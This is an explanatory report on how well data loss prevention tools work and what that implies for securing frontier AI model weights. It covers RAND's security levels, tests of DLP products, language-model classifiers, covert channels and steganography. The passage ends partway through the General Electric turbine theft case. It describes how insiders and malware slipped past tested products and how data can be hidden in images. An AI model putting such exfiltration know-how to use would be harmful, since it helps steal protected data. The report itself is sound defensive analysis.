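# What the track record of data loss prevention tools implies for securing frontier model weights

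## What DLP tools do and what AI laboratories need to protect

Data loss prevention (DLP) software looks for sensitive data inside an organisation and logs, warns about or blocks its movement out. Companies have used it for about twenty years, mostly to keep customer records, payment details and confidential documents from leaving by email, web upload or USB stick. The laboratories that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models also have to protect the models' weights from thieves. Weights have little in common with customer records, so only part of what companies have learned about DLP is likely to apply to them.

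### Model weights and training artifacts

A large AI model is stored mostly as a very long list of numbers, called model weights. Training starts with weights that do nothing useful and adjusts them, using an enormous amount of text and other data, until the model predicts well. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how weights might be stolen and how to prevent it by the American research organisation RAND (2024), focuses on weights because they are the product of every expensive input to a model: processors, data, and algorithmic improvements. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a rival who wanted to reproduce either set of weights without stealing them would have to assemble all of those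 inputs again.

A thief with a copy of the weights needs much less computing power than the developer used to train the model. RAND put the cost of running a finished model (inference) at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process and produce. At that rate, GPT-4's training budget would buy some 15 trillion tokens of output. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but might be able to infer it from the weights themselves. The thief can then run the model without the developer's restrictions and with no one monitoring its use.

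The developer also cannot take back a leaked copy. By 2024, RAND had counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The news stories it cites concern a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

Laboratories also need to protect their training artifacts, the other sensitive products of model development: source code, datasets, training recipes, research notes, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. Unlike the other artifacts, checkpoints behave just like finished weights as files. RAND left most training artifacts out of its study, partly because they are harder to protect. An engineer can memorize an architecture and leave with it, and many more people need to know the architecture than need access to the weights. Training data often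 comes from public web pages or commercial sellers, so the laboratory never had exclusive control of it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) has since extended RAND's analysis to the techniques and know-how behind the models.

### What a DLP tool does

*Data loss prevention as a privacy-enhancing technology* (Stallings, 2020) describes DLP as a set of technologies that detect sensitive data and prevent people from using it without authorization, sending it to the wrong recipient or storing it in the wrong place. This definition includes unintentional losses, such as when an employee emails a sensitive spreadsheet home to finish it over the weekend.

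DLP tools were developed for offices where data moves constantly. *Data Loss Prevention* (Liu and Kuhn, 2010) described a typical enterprise as handling millions of emails and moving thousands of files daily, nearly all of it ordinary business. A DLP tool has to identify the harmful transfers without disrupting the rest. It also has to monitor insiders, which older security products mostly did not do. *When Data Is a Risk* (Haller, 2014) compared the older approach to a medieval town wall, with firewalls and virus scanners to keep outsiders out. Edward Snowden, the contractor who took a large store of classified material from the US National Security Agency in 2013, was already an insider, and the agency learned of the loss from the press.

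Practitioners sort data into three states, and the tools work differently on each.

Data at rest is data in storage, such as files on a server, a database that seldom changes or documents on a laptop. Protecting it is mostly a matter of finding out what data the organisation has and where. A software agent searches the storage systems, scans the contents of each file and records where the sensitive material is. It must either decrypt an encrypted file or treat the whole file as sensitive. Stallings points out that the resulting log must also be protected, because an intruder could use it to find the sensitive material.

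Data in motion is data crossing a network, such as an email attachment, a web upload or a transfer to cloud storage. To inspect it, the tool captures the packets (the small pieces in which networks send data), reassembles them into the original file and scans it as it would a file at rest. The tool can do this passively on a copy of the traffic, which doesn't slow the network but only lets the tool raise an alarm. It can also sit in the traffic's path and forward each packet itself, which lets it stop a transfer but slows the network and uses computing power.

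Data in use is data open on someone's machine, such as a document in a word processor or a record on a support worker's screen. DLP software on that machine monitors for copying, printing and saving to portable drives.

### Host-based tools, network-based tools and four control points

Host-based DLP tools run on each computer they protect, while network-based tools run on separate equipment at the edge of the organisation's network. Together they offer four control points, or places where a tool can inspect the data.

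The file system is the earliest of the four. A tool there checks a file when a program tries to read it, and can block the read. A tool at the clipboard checks text on its way from one program to another, which catches someone pasting a paragraph from a confidential document into a web form. A tool at the computer's network connection examines what a program is about to send. A tool at the network gateway, where the organisation's traffic meets the outside world, can examine what every machine sends if it can decrypt the traffic.

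None of the four control points gives a DLP tool both the original data and safety from tampering. At the file system, the tool can inspect a file in its original form. By the time the same data reaches the gateway, a program may have compressed, re-encoded or encrypted it. But the other three control points are all on the user's computer, where anyone with full control can tamper with the tool or turn it off. Nobody can do that to a gateway from a workstation.

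When the tool finds something, it can log the event, warn the user or block the transfer. Current products also offer options in between. Microsoft's documentation for Purview lists a pop-up warning, a block that the user can override by typing a justification, a block with no override and, for files at rest, moving the file to a quarantine folder. By default, Purview also records all the activity it monitors in an audit log. Microsoft advises customers to first run a new policy in simulation, which records matches without enforcing the policy, to see how much legitimate work it would interrupt. Purview's coverage has expanded as office habits have changed and now includes, in preview, what employees send to AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek.

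The choice of response matters more for some data than for others. If an employee sends a customer list to the wrong person, a log entry lets the company notify the customers and perhaps get the recipient to delete the file. Once a complete set of weights has been stolen, the thief can run the model, though a log entry is still useful to investigators.

Egress control is a wider term than DLP. It covers any limit on which destinations traffic leaving a network may reach, what kinds of traffic may leave, and how much. A gateway that blocks documents containing card numbers and a firewall rule that lets a server talk to only three named machines are both examples. The firewall rule does not inspect content, so it can run on simpler software, but it suits only a server whose legitimate traffic somebody can describe in advance.

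### Accident, insider and intruder

Data gets out in three quite different ways, and a control that deals well with one may be useless against another.

The first is accident, such as when someone attaches the wrong file or uploads a document to a public folder. The person isn't trying to hide anything, so the data travels in its ordinary form, and an on-screen warning may be enough to stop it.

Deliberate misuse by an insider, someone with legitimate access, is harder to stop. Insiders know what is valuable and where it is, may well know which controls are in place, and can disguise the data before sending it. But the organisation still decides what software runs on their work computers and what their accounts can open, and it can question them afterwards.

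An intruder, or malicious software acting for one, may also take control of a machine. In the worst case, the intruder has complete control and can disable any protective software on the machine. Exfiltration is the unauthorized removal of data, whether by an insider or an intruder.

In practice, insiders and outside intruders can be hard to tell apart, because an intruder who steals an employee's password looks like the employee to most monitoring. RAND notes that measures that reduce the risk from insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as them.

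Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), the telecoms company's annual survey, gives rough proportions. It attributes 61% of breaches to system intrusion, 17% to social engineering (tricking people into giving access), 10% to basic attacks on web applications, 8% to miscellaneous errors and 3% to privilege misuse. The first three categories are mostly the work of outsiders, errors correspond to accidents, and privilege misuse roughly corresponds to insiders. Two years earlier, errors made up 25% and privilege misuse 8%. Accidents may not have become rarer, however, because these are shares of all breaches and system intrusion's share rose from 36% over the same period. The survey also covers organisations of every kind and can count only the breaches that somebody noticed, so it can easily miss an insider who quietly copies a file and keeps the job. It is therefore weak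 evidence about who would try to steal a frontier model, though a fair guide to what an ordinary company faces.

### RAND's scale of attackers and security levels

Most discussion of weight security rates attackers and defenses on the scale in RAND's 2024 study. Its five operational capacities (OC1 to OC5) classify attackers by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and its five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5) classify systems by which of those attackers they can stop. The table condenses the definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint in full.

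| Attacker | Resources for one operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 can likely stop amateur attempts |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 can likely stop most moderate-effort or untargeted professional attacks |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | SL3 can likely stop criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
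| OC4, leading state-level institutions | About 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state backing | SL4 can likely stop most of their standard operations |
| OC5, the same institutions' top priorities | About 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure built over decades | SL5 could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states |

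RAND deliberately weakened the wording at the last step, from "can likely" to "could plausibly be claimed to". In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The experts it interviewed largely agreed about the measures for the two lowest levels but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The upper levels are therefore better read as informed targets than as tested guarantees.

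RAND's scale first requires defence against insiders at the third level, SL3. A laboratory could fully meet SL2 with no particular defence against its own staff, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

The study also lists 38 distinct ways to attack weights, in nine categories. They include unpatched software, stolen passwords, bribery, extortion, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. RAND found real cases of the large majority being used, though not necessarily against an AI laboratory. Eight are probably beyond OC1 to OC3 but within reach of OC4 or OC5, so a company used to ordinary criminals may never have thought about them. Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. DLP can address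 many of these attacks only at the final step, when the data moves over a network or onto a portable drive, and it does not prevent physical theft of the storage hardware.

### A database, a document and a set of weights

The table compares the assets. The first two rows describe common office practice, and the third draws on RAND's account of frontier models.

| Asset | Size | Copies | People who need it | Legitimate reasons to leave |
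|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer database | Often gigabytes, but a few rows are already a loss | One main copy, plus extracts in spreadsheets, reports and shared folders | Sales, support, finance, analysts | Many: payment processors, business partners, regulators, the customers themselves |
| Design document | Kilobytes to megabytes; the main idea may fit in a conversation | Many, across laptops, email, chat and people's memories | Everyone who works on the design | Several: contractors, suppliers, lawyers |
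| Model weights | Up to terabytes | Few, if the laboratory keeps them on a limited set of servers | Few need to read the file itself | Few: mainly transfers between data centres and delivery to a customer who runs the model |

Two entries in the bottom row need qualifying. The number of people is disputed. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a laboratory cuts the number of people with access to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. The answer depends largely on what "access" means, since most people who work with a model need to send it inputs and see its outputs but don't need to copy the file.

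The few copies are also in heavy use. RAND identifies five settings in which a laboratory has to protect weights: training, research, internal use, public service over the internet, and on-premises deployment. Public service has to be available around the clock, so the laboratory cannot keep the weights offline, but it sends customers only the model's answers and the weights stay on the server. In on-premises deployment, by contrast, a separate organisation runs the model on its own, so the laboratory has to send it the whole file.

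## Searching outgoing content for sensitive patterns

Most DLP tools decide what to block by searching outgoing content for signs of sensitive data, such as a card number, a patient's diagnosis or the word "confidential". This method, called content inspection, has done fairly well in public tests against accidental leaks but badly against deliberate evasion.

### How content inspection works

Suppose an employee uploads a compressed spreadsheet of customer records to a file-sharing website. The data loss prevention tool first has to intercept the upload, on the employee's computer or at the network gateway.

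Web traffic is normally encrypted, so a gateway can inspect it only by decrypting it between the employee's computer and the website. Burlend (2017), in *Beyond data loss prevention*, a white paper for the security company NCC Group, describes how this works. The gateway intercepts the employee's request, opens its own encrypted connection to the website and checks the website's certificate, which proves the site's identity. It then creates a new certificate and uses it to set up a second encrypted connection with the employee's computer. When the employee sends data, the gateway decrypts it, inspects it, encrypts it again and passes it on to the website. This slows the network and exposes employees' private browsing to the gateway, and careless handling of the keys could weaken the encryption for everyone.

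Next the tool extracts the text. It unpacks the compressed file, recognizes the spreadsheet format and reads the cells. It needs a separate parser for every format that employees use. *DLP Solutions Directory*, a market guide that an employee of the DLP vendor Cyberhaven last updated in May 2026, lists one product that supports over 400 formats and another that supports over 1,800, according to their makers. The tool cannot read a file that the employee has encrypted, but Burlend notes that the organisation can set it to block or flag all such files.

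The tool then searches the text, usually with a regular expression, which is a compact description of what a piece of text looks like, such as "sixteen digits, perhaps with spaces". Sixteen digits could also be an order number, so many tools check whether the last digit matches the one calculated from the others by the Luhn formula, as it does on a payment card. A random number passes this check one time in ten, so the check removes about nine-tenths of the chance matches.

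No such formula exists for most sensitive text. In *Data Leakage Prevention*, a report for the security company ERNW on a test of two products, Luft (2009) called regular expressions the most common technique and warned that they cause many false alarms because they ignore context. Luft also listed dictionaries that score a document by its words, statistical models that learn from examples, and comparison with registered copies of the organisation's own files.

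Finally, the tool applies a rule, usually based on both the match and the circumstances. An email containing one customer's address may be ordinary business, but 5,000 addresses sent to a private account probably aren't. DWP's *Security Standard* (2026), which sets DLP requirements for the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, suggests that email gateways look for large volumes of data, National Insurance numbers and recipients outside government.

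Rules for AI services can also alter outgoing data. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a payments company's gateway for requests to outside language models. The gateway can block a request, mask the sensitive values, or replace each one with a realistic substitute and restore the original in the model's reply. Masking is simpler than substitution but can interfere with the task, since a model cannot apply an age limit if the date of birth is masked.

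### Three products and three kinds of sender

A Swiss research team published the most informative public test of content inspection in 2015. The team installed host-based products from three unnamed major vendors, each on a workstation with the same three rules. One rule blocked any document containing email addresses, using the vendor's ready-made pattern. The other two each blocked documents containing a made-up keyword. The researchers then used their own test program to send an outside web server matching material, including pasted text, Word, Excel and PDF documents, and compressed files.

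Vendors rarely explain how their products work, so the researchers inferred it from the timing of the alerts. A product that raised an alert while a program was reading a file had to be monitoring the file system. If the alert came only when the program tried to send the data, the product was monitoring the network connection.

The team considered three kinds of sender. An employee making ordinary use of the web does nothing to disguise the data. A malicious insider on a company-managed computer may disguise it but can use only the web browser. Malware with full control of the machine can run any program. The table gives the results and the control points the team judged necessary for each case.

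| Sender | Result | Control points that could block the leak | Control points useful for detection and investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee browsing normally | All three products stopped file uploads by the commonest route | File system and clipboard together, or the computer's network connection, or the gateway | The computer's network connection or the gateway |
| Malicious insider with only a browser | No product prevented leaks | File system and clipboard together | The computer's network connection or the gateway |
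| Malware with full control | No product prevented leaks | No combination is sufficient | The gateway |

The products did well on ordinary browsing but still had gaps. One let pasted text through unchecked, and another missed one kind of compressed file. A user could have leaked data through either gap without meaning any harm.

The three products monitored the wrong places to catch the insider. Two monitored the clipboard and the network connection, while the third monitored only the files the browser opened. None had both control points the team considered necessary, which inspect data before the browser can change it. A vendor could fix this, and the team thought its recommendations would considerably improve all three products.

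A better product would not solve the malware problem, because malware with full control can disable every control point except the gateway. The gateway can match only content it can read, but the team kept it in the last column because it still records which machine connected to which destination.

Customers would have had trouble learning any of this from the vendors. Only one of the three openly disclosed the limitation, and another advertised protection against insiders and malware, a claim the researchers found to be false.

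The test covered only web traffic. The products are now more than a decade old, so the individual failures may well no longer occur. The argument about full control depends much less on the version of the software.

### Magazine reviews and smaller tests

Magazines had given some of the same products high marks. Their reviewers mostly asked whether a product worked as its buyer would use it, and the marks may have been fair by that standard. Network World's *DLP tools deliver strong endpoint protection* (2012) reviewed products from Sophos, Trend Micro, Verdasys and Websense, plus an email appliance from Cisco. Six other vendors, including Symantec and McAfee, declined to take part. The testers concluded that the products worked well against unintended releases, but that IT staff needed to be "extra vigilant" if a user was determined to find holes.

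The testers found that three of the products initially failed to stop sensitive uploads from one popular web browser. The vendors' workarounds fixed all but one of those failures. Only the Sophos product passed every endpoint test without a workaround. The reviewers were broadly pleased with DLP, but they distinguished between accidents and adversaries in much the same way as the Swiss team.

Other reviews offer weaker evidence. Rich (2010), in *You Should Ignore the NetworkWorld DLP Review*, complained that an earlier NetworkWorld review covered only two vendors, focused on the management screens and tested neither accuracy nor performance. Vendors have also paid for comparisons, such as Tolly's *Trend Micro DLP5 vs. McAfee Host Data Loss Prevention 3*, which Trend Micro commissioned.

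In *Do Data Loss Prevention Systems Really Work?*, a chapter in the proceedings of a digital forensics conference, Ghorbanian, Fryklund and Axelsson (2015) evaluated four systems, three of them in detail. They found considerable weaknesses in the systems' general effectiveness and in how easily someone could disable them. Network World's testers found, more reassuringly, that the rules still applied to them when they logged in as Windows administrators, but the magazine did not report any attempt to turn the software off.

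Luft's test, which concentrated on USB drives, had the least favourable results on accidental leaks. Both products blocked a simple text file containing a forbidden word, but they failed enough of the other checks that Luft concluded they could not assure protection even against accidental leaks, which they were mainly meant to prevent. One, for instance, monitored only part of a USB hard drive. The results in 2012 and 2015 may have been better because the products had matured, or just because the testers tried different routes.

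These tests show whether a product can stop a particular transfer in a laboratory. They did not measure how many real leaks a DLP tool stops in an ordinary year. They also did not measure how often employees make each kind of mistake, which a company would want to know.

### The case for stopping accidents

Defenders of DLP can reply that vendors built it to stop accidents, and that accidents are worth stopping. *Reducing data exfiltration by malicious insiders*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the country's protective security authority, describes malicious insiders as relatively rare. It says most insider breaches come from staff trying to do their jobs, often by working around security rules that make those jobs harder. Verizon's 2026 survey similarly attributes more than twice as many breaches to errors as to privilege misuse.

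Burlend reports that UK regulators issued ten fines over email between 2011 and 2016, for a total of £960,250. Most went to councils, hospitals and other public bodies that had sent personal data to the wrong people or exposed it in an email, and a rule against emailing such data might have prevented many of them. But the Telegraph's publisher was fined £30,000 for emailing hundreds of thousands of people to urge them to vote Conservative, and a content filter would not have stopped that message because it contained nothing secret.

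Employees now make the same kind of mistake with AI assistants. Palmer (2026), in *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year*, reported a 93% rise in employees' attempts to upload sensitive data as these assistants spread through companies. Someone who pastes a customer complaint into a chatbot to get a summary has no reason to disguise it, so content inspection has a reasonable chance of catching it.

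Organisations can also audit logs of who opened which files. Burlend describes a call centre that sets an alert for any employee who opens 10% more customer records than an agreed number. The alert gives investigators the employee's name, the files and the times. NCSC treats this kind of audit as a fallback for when prevention and monitoring are not possible, and advises organisations to consider who could edit the logs. It lists DLP software as one of eleven technical controls to consider, along with measures such as restrictions on external storage devices.

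DWP's standard shows how a large organisation can use DLP without expecting too much of it. The department requires content inspection at its internet gateways, except where the application sending the data has its own DLP. Traffic that will be encrypted must be inspected first, and the department must regularly assess how well its endpoint tools work. New controls at first only log, then notify users, and start blocking transfers only after the data's owner approves. The department also plans penetration tests that try to circumvent the controls.

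This is a good defence of DLP for a benefits office or a hospital, where most of the harm comes from many small leaks and preventing half of them is a real gain. A laboratory guarding one set of weights benefits much less from a tool that stops careless leaks but only records the others.

### Language models as classifiers

The biggest change in content inspection since 2015 has been the use of language models to identify what a text is about. Pattern matching can find a string that looks like a password, while a language model can also detect a password in the middle of a sentence or classify an example in a tutorial as harmless.

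*Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) compared a language model with 48 regular expressions. The main test used 1,000 synthetic documents in seven categories. The model was Qwen 3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, further trained on 78,358 samples, about half of them synthetic texts from GPT-4. It runs on the organisation's own hardware, so the organisation can classify sensitive documents without sending them to an outside company.

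| Category | Correct with patterns | Correct with the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials, such as passwords and access keys | 84.0% | 96.0% |
| Harmless documents | 87.2% | 98.0% |
| Personal data | 52.0% | 100.0% |
| Financial records | 48.0% | 100.0% |
| Malicious content | 38.0% | 95.3% |
| Confidential documents | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Medical records | 0.0% | 68.0% |
| Overall | 52.7% | 95.0% |

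Among the sensitive categories, the patterns did best on credentials, which often have a fixed format, and failed completely on confidential text and medical records, which don't. The model's weak score on medical records matters less than it seems to, because it labelled all 32 records it got wrong as personal data or confidential, and a DLP tool could block them under either label.

General-purpose commercial models did worse than the trained one, mainly because they flagged too many harmless documents. Four models from 2025 wrongly flagged between 22.4% and 63.2% of these documents, against 2.0% for the trained model. Newer versions have replaced all four, and Dobrovolskyi did not tune the instructions for each model, so the gap may be smaller today. On another 500 documents from public datasets, the trained model scored 93.8% and the best commercial model tested on them scored 86.4%.

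Dobrovolskyi built the classifier, the categories and the main test, so it would help to have someone else repeat the test. Two reviewers rechecked a sample of 200 documents and found that some of the test's labels were wrong. With those labels corrected, the classifier was 90.8% accurate on the sample. Nobody in the study tried to hide anything from the classifier, so its scores apply to accidental leaks and leave open how it would do against a malicious insider.

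The model also took 22,000 times as long as the patterns, at 4.4 seconds per document compared with 0.2 milliseconds. At that speed, an office that sends a million documents a day would need about 51 copies of the model running around the clock. An organisation could reduce the load by checking documents with the patterns first and giving the model only the doubtful cases.

Searching text with language models can be inexpensive. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025), a study of sensitive information in the source files that researchers upload with their preprints, estimated that checking the comments in 100,000 papers would cost about $16 with an open model and more than $280 with GPT-5, counting only the cost of reading the text. The study also found that language models could detect credentials that fit no recognizable format, but they tended to flag too much when looking for personal data.

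Vendors have started to sell such classifiers. According to *DLP Solutions Directory*, the vendor Nightfall reports more than 100 AI-based detection models, some of which use language models to classify files. The payments company's gateway combines ordinary patterns with a purpose-trained model, but its designers say it reduces exposure and does not guarantee that no sensitive value gets out.

### Missing tests of current products

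No independent test comparable to the Swiss one appears to exist for the DLP products of 2025 and 2026. Buyers have analysts' reports instead. IDC, a market research firm, assessed nine vendors against 19 criteria in 2025, but *DLP Solutions Directory* advises buyers to run trials with their own data.

For *DLP Review*, updated in February 2026, Hafa tried six data loss prevention products over a month for the technology research site AIMultiple and scored them on 17 features. Totals ranged from 6 to 17. All six products kept an audit trail, but classification was a weakness, and one product could not tell confidential data from other data. The review mostly counts features and does not test the products against an adversary. AIMultiple also has vendors among its customers.

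Testers do run adversarial trials of security products other than DLP tools. In the second quarter of 2026, NSS Labs tested a cloud security service from Zscaler, which also sells DLP, with 4,873 malware samples, 317 exploits and 583 attacks that used evasion techniques. AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test March-June 2026* (2026) covered 16 business security products. Both tests concentrated on incoming threats and did not measure whether sensitive data could get out.

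This may change. NSS Labs has published a method for testing products that supervise companies' AI systems. Sensitive data exposure is one of the seven areas it covers, with test cases that try to bypass the product. Until results appear, a laboratory that wants to know how a current DLP tool handles a determined insider will have to run its own tests.

### Weights, documents and code

Content inspection has almost nothing to match in a weight file, which is billions of binary numbers, apart from a short readable header in some formats. The file contains no card numbers or confidential paragraphs, and a language model reading it as text would find nothing meaningful.

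A laboratory could instead write a rule for the file's type or extension, and at least one of the products Hafa tried allows this. Such a rule could catch an engineer who uploads a checkpoint to the wrong storage folder, because people who make honest mistakes generally leave the file unchanged. The size of the weights also makes them difficult to scan. One of the products in Luft's 2009 test froze the computer while it analyzed a file of about 5 gigabytes. Current products presumably do better, but the weights of a trillion-parameter model are 400 times as large as that file. A laboratory can block a transfer that large because of its size or destination, without reading its contents.

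Content inspection works worst against the people most likely to steal weights. RAND's security levels from SL3 upwards concern insiders, criminal groups and states, and the products the Swiss team tested did not prevent leaks by a malicious insider or malware.

Content inspection may protect weights better by catching the credentials that give access to them than by catching the weights themselves. RAND's list of ways to attack weights includes stolen passwords, and Dobrovolskyi's patterns scored higher on credentials than on any other sensitive category. AI researchers paste code into chatbots and post preprints, and catching an access key in either before it goes out closes off a route to the servers.

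Research notes and training recipes are readable, so patterns can find a project's code name or a "confidential" marking in them. But a description of a new training method has no fixed format to match, and the patterns in Dobrovolskyi's test missed all the confidential documents. A language model might recognize such a description. The test's categories included military and internal business documents but not AI research, so a laboratory would need to train and test a classifier on its own material.

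Sensitive source code is hard to detect because so much code is public or trivial. Cloudflare (2026) narrowed its DLP service's source-code detection to whole files in July, after partial scans had produced too many false alarms. Detecting whole files may be enough for a company worried about losing its codebase, but a laboratory may care just as much about a few lines that make training cheaper.

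## Covert channels and steganography

Even if an organisation blocks all encrypted files, a thief has less conspicuous ways to get data past content inspection. Steganography hides a message inside ordinary-looking content, such as a holiday photograph, so the tool finds nothing to block. A covert channel passes information through something not meant to carry it. Both problems are older than DLP software, and early research on covert channels produced a defence that limits how much a hidden message can carry, even if nobody finds it.

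### The confinement problem

In the early 1970s, many people shared each large computer and often ran programs that somebody else had written. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the risk to a customer who gives private data to such a program. The program needs the data to do its work, so the customer cannot deny it access. The customer can use wrong results as evidence to demand compensation, but there will generally be no sign of a leak if the program passes the data to its owner. The confinement problem is how to run the program so that it cannot pass information to anyone except the customer.

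A program that could not call on any other program, including the operating system, would be safely confined, but Lampson thought this rule impractical. The alternative is to trust the operating system, whose designers must then find and block every path by which information could escape. Some paths use storage that another program can read. Others use legitimate outputs, such as the bill for the program's services. The rest are covert channels, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is. Designers could block the storage paths fairly easily once they had found them all, but there was probably no rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

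Lampson proposed that the customer should determine what goes into bills and covert channels. For instance, a customer can work out the bill from a published price list, so the program can't put anything else in it. The operating system would have to enforce the customer's choices on the covert channels, perhaps by slowing the program down, and the overhead might be high. A customer willing to accept some leakage could reduce that overhead by only limiting each channel's capacity, the most information it can carry in a given time. A bill in a suitably restricted form can carry only a few bits, or a few tens of bits.

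Steven Lipner reached a similar view of the drawbacks in a 1975 reply. Lecture slides from Purdue University quote its conclusion that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little effect on efficiency, but closing covert channels seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

### The Orange Book's limits

Ten years later, the US Department of Defense (1985) gave figures for acceptable leakage in *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, usually called the Orange Book. The department's evaluators used this standard to judge whether a computer was fit to hold classified information. Its definition of covert channels was broader than Lampson's and included misused storage. According to the standard, any computer holding information at several levels of classification had some slow covert channels deep in its design. Removing them could be very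 expensive, and slowing them down often slowed the computer for its legitimate users.

The Orange Book called a covert channel's capacity high if it exceeded 100 bits per second, roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time. The Department of Defense did not consider a computer secure if secrets could leak as fast as an ordinary device could display them. The Orange Book deemed channels below one bit per second acceptable in most settings. It also said that, wherever possible, the computer should be able to audit the use of any channel that might exceed one bit every ten seconds, so that administrators could detect and deal with a serious leak.

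These limits were a judgement about what designers could reasonably achieve, and they still allowed real losses. At one bit per second, a spy could leak a 3,000-character page in under seven hours and about 1,300 pages in a year of continuous use.

### Detecting a hidden message or limiting its size

A steganography detector estimates whether a picture or other file contains a hidden message, and it can miss a message or flag an innocent file. A capacity limit works without detecting messages. The defender calculates the most hidden data that could leave through a particular outlet by any method, then reduces that amount until losing it would be tolerable. The limit does not identify a thief or stop a leak small enough to fit within it.

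Provos and Honeyman (2001), in *Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet*, searched for hidden messages after news reports that terrorists were putting them in online pictures. They downloaded two million images from eBay auctions, used statistical tests to pick out the suspicious ones, and tried to unlock any hidden messages by guessing passwords from a dictionary, but found none.

That result is hard to interpret because the detector could miss many hidden messages. The researchers calibrated it on about 1,500 photographs from one digital camera. It raised no false alarms on these, but it missed between 2% and 60% of hidden messages, depending on which program had hidden them. It could not detect the latest version of one program at all. Shorter messages were harder to detect, and password guessing could confirm a message only if its password was weak. The scan is therefore fair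 evidence that carelessly hidden messages were not common on eBay, but weak evidence about careful senders.

Provos and Honeyman chose to risk missing messages rather than raise many false alarms. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of innocent images, a scan of two million would produce 20,000 false alarms, and investigators might have to check them all to find one real message. Detectors and hiding programs have changed since 2001, so the percentages are out of date. A company that scans all its outgoing pictures still faces this trade-off, because nearly all of them are innocent.

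### Measuring what web traffic could carry

A limit on the total bytes an office sends over the web would catch only very large leaks, because ordinary browsing already sends so much data. In *Towards Quantification of Network-Based Information Leaks via HTTP*, Borders and Prakash recorded half an hour of browsing on a social network, during which one computer sent over 1.3 megabytes, enough to hold about 195,000 credit card numbers.

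Most of those bytes are predictable, though. A browser sends the same description of itself with each request, returns identifiers it received from the website, and mostly requests addresses that appeared on the page it just loaded. Anyone who had seen the earlier traffic could predict most of the next request, and the predictable part cannot carry new information.

The researchers' software predicts each request from earlier traffic and the rules of HTTP, then counts the changes needed to turn the predicted request into the real one. If the user clicks one of 64 links on a page, the choice counts as six bits, because log₂ 64 = 6. The later version also adds an allowance for the timing of the request. If the assumptions about timing are right, the total is an upper limit on the size of a leak, even if the thief has encrypted or disguised the data.

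In the first tests, on six half-hour browsing sessions, the software discounted between 94% and 99.7% of the bytes. Borders and Prakash presented further work at a major security conference in *Quantifying Information Leaks in Outbound Web Traffic* (2009). In the same week, Kevin Borders filed a patent application, *Method, system and computer program product for comparing or measuring information content* (2009), with detailed results for an improved version that also ran the scripts on each page to predict the requests they would generate. The results cover 30 days of web traffic from ten co-workers, friends and relatives, who made 507,505 requests totalling 475 megabytes. The table shows the average request size under four ways of counting.

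| What the software counted | Average per request |
|---|---|
| Every byte | 980 bytes |
| Everything except expected standard headers | 243 bytes |
| What remained after ordinary compression | 132 bytes |
| Differences from the predicted request, plus timing | 15.8 bytes |

On average, the improved method discounted 98.5% of the bytes. At 15.8 bytes per request, the ten people's traffic could have carried about 8 megabytes of hidden data over the month, or about 27 kilobytes per person per day, which is some nine pages of plain text. In another demonstration, Borders added a 100-kilobyte leak to a typical working day's traffic. The leak was barely noticeable in the raw byte count but stood out clearly in the new measurement.

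A gateway could further reduce the room left for hidden data. Borders calculated that delaying each request by a random time of up to one second would remove about five bits of timing information from it. The gateway could also fetch a page's images and scripts itself, so that fewer requests from the user's computer would leave the network. Software on that computer could help by reporting what the user had clicked and typed. The gateway would not need to trust these reports, because a false one would only raise the measurement and draw attention to the computer.

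The method had practical limits. The software could not predict requests from browser plug-ins, so it counted more of their content as a possible leak. On a laptop it processed only 1.7 megabits per second, too slow for a large network. The study also left out the contents of webmail messages to protect the volunteers' privacy. Borders and Prakash noted that the approach suits email poorly, because most of an email is free text that the software cannot predict. Websites have also changed a lot since 2009, so the measurements would need repeating before a company relied on them.

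### The theft of General Electric's turbine designs

Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer in General Electric's power division, worked on steam turbine seals. While working there, he was also building two companies in China that developed turbine seals, according to the Second Circuit's summary of the trial evidence in *United States v. Zheng* (2024). He had told GE about one outside business in January 2016, and GE had replied that he must be extremely careful not to use its proprietary information there.

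In 2017 and 2018 Zheng hid GE files inside ordinary-looking pictures and emailed the pictures from his work account to his personal one. The files included manufacturing drawings for gas turbine blades, designs for combustion chamber parts, and 40 files on the design and testing of carbon seals. He also sent files on brush seals and seal-testing equipment to a nephew in China, whom prosecutors charged as a co-conspirator.

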